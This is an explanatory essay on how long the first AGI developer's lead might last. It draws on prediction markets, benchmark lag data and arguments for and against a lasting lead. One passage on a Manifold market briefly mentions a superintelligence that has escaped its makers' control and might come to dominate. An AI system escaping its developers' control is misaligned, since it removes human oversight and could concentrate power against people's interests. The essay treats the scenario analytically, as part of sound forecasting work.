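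Manifold's traders appear to expect a much faster change, but their market is small and its prices are inconsistent. The market, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, requires superintelligence to arrive and cause major disruption within six months of the first AGI. In February 2026 its 20 traders gave a 20% chance of this before 2030. Metaculus' forecasts from the previous autumn implied about a 30% chance of AGI before 2030. If both figures were right, AGI built before 2030 would have about a two-thirds chance of being followed by a fast take-off. The traders also gave "Before 2025" a 1.3% chance and "Before 2026" a 1.2% chance, although both dates had passed and the later date can't have a lower probability than the earlier one.

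### How long would the lead be?

Metaculus' list of AGI questions includes none about lead time, the time between the first organization reaching AGI and the second. The closest substitute is the Manifold market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. It resolves Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second. It stood at 64% in April 2025.

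That 64% conflicts less with Metaculus' 5% than it seems to. The Manifold market starts from superintelligence instead of AGI and has no five-year limit. It would also count a superintelligence that belonged to a government or had escaped its makers' control. *The polarity problem* calls a future shaped by one such system "unipolar", and a company could be first to AGI without having any power in that future. The market also has only 18 traders and closes in 2300, so almost nobody has a reason to correct its price.

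Data on existing models can show how long leads last today. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers can't see the test data. Epoch AI uses its own index of capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate comparison of hacking skills.

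| Follower | Time behind the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model, same day | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
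| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The private benchmarks probably measure a follower's real ability better, because developers can tune a model to tests they can see. If so, the shorter lags in the table understate how long imitation takes.

The lead over the closest rival is much shorter than any of these. In late November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) called Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck". If AGI arrived in a race this close, the runner-up might be only weeks behind.

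### The case that a short lead could last

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AGI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose company A reaches AGI three months before company B, and AGI makes research ten times as fast. In those three months, A makes as much progress as it would previously have made in thirty. B then reaches AGI and speeds up too. A is still three months ahead, but that lead now represents ten times as much progress as before. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a path to superintelligence in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up.

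Faster research by itself doesn't lengthen A's lead in time, because B can repeat A's steps three months later if it has the resources A had at the same stage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models international agreements to pause AI development. In its model, a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader needs 71% of the leader's current research capacity to avoid falling further behind, because the leader had that much capacity six months earlier. Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower needs half the leader's current computing power. A follower with less can still keep pace if it picks up enough of the leader's ideas.

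The leader can widen its lead by depriving followers of resources or ideas. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggests that the United States and its allies might outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. It also considers a race for resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If that race is winner-takes-all, a country with 60% of the world economy could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources and become dominant that way. If not, space could help a dominant country stay dominant but couldn't make it dominant. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but finds even that "strikingly plausible".

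A company might also extend its lead through its customers. In an interview quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that human-level models will learn on the job. Copies of the leading model would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, which would improve the model and bring it more work. A rival that reached the same level three months later would find many of those jobs taken.

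### The case that being first matters little

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no threshold in AI development brings sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed world politics at once. AGI, they say, would have no obvious moment of arrival, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no new reason to act.

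Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the winner would dominate, first because knowledge spreads. They think it infeasible to keep secrets among the hundreds of thousands of people who work in AI, mostly in private companies. They also think countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. They believe America's advantage over China lies more in its cloud computing, digitization and workforce training than in its models, which they put at most six to twelve months ahead. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

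They also distinguish capability (what an AI system can do) from power (what people let it do). A model that can design a factory doesn't own land, hire workers or hold a building permit. If this distinction is right, a company could be far ahead in capability and still need customers, courts and regulators to let it use that capability.

This argument is strongest against the idea that AGI would transform the whole economy within months. It is weaker if a company uses AGI mainly to build better AI, because that company wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect computing limits, costs and the slow collection of real-world data to hold such a company back. They concede they could be wrong and that self-improving AI could bring sudden changes, but they think those changes might come well before or well after AI meets any definition of AGI.

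### What evidence would change minds?

The two sides roughly agree on how far behind the followers are. They disagree about how much a few months are worth, and about whether the gap will stay that short once AI does most AI research. An invented example shows how much the second point matters. A forecaster gives the first organization a 10% chance of a lead longer than a year, a 40% chance of dominating with such a lead, and a 1% chance otherwise:

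0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1% = 4.9%

That is almost exactly Metaculus' figure. If new evidence raised the chance of a long lead to 30%, the total would be 12.7%, even if the odds on who will be first stayed the same.

Once AI does most of the research at the leading laboratories, the lag between their models and open-weight models will be evidence of whether a lead can last. A lag that stayed at three or four months would be strong evidence against a lasting lead, while one that grew from four months to a year would support it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's answers. If that happens, it will show that governments and companies can slow imitation, but not that a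 leader pulls away without such measures.

The lag in months could also stay the same while the gap in capability grew. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in early 2026 equaled eight points on its index. If progress became five times as fast, the same lag would equal forty points, twice the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gap that large would test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but would refute it only if the leader also used its better models to gain military strength or a much larger share of the economy within a year or two.

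All of these lags depend on what companies release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that did not release its best model would also prevent imitators from training on its answers, so its real lead could grow while the published lag shrank. Outside evaluators could detect this only by testing several companies' unreleased models at the same time.
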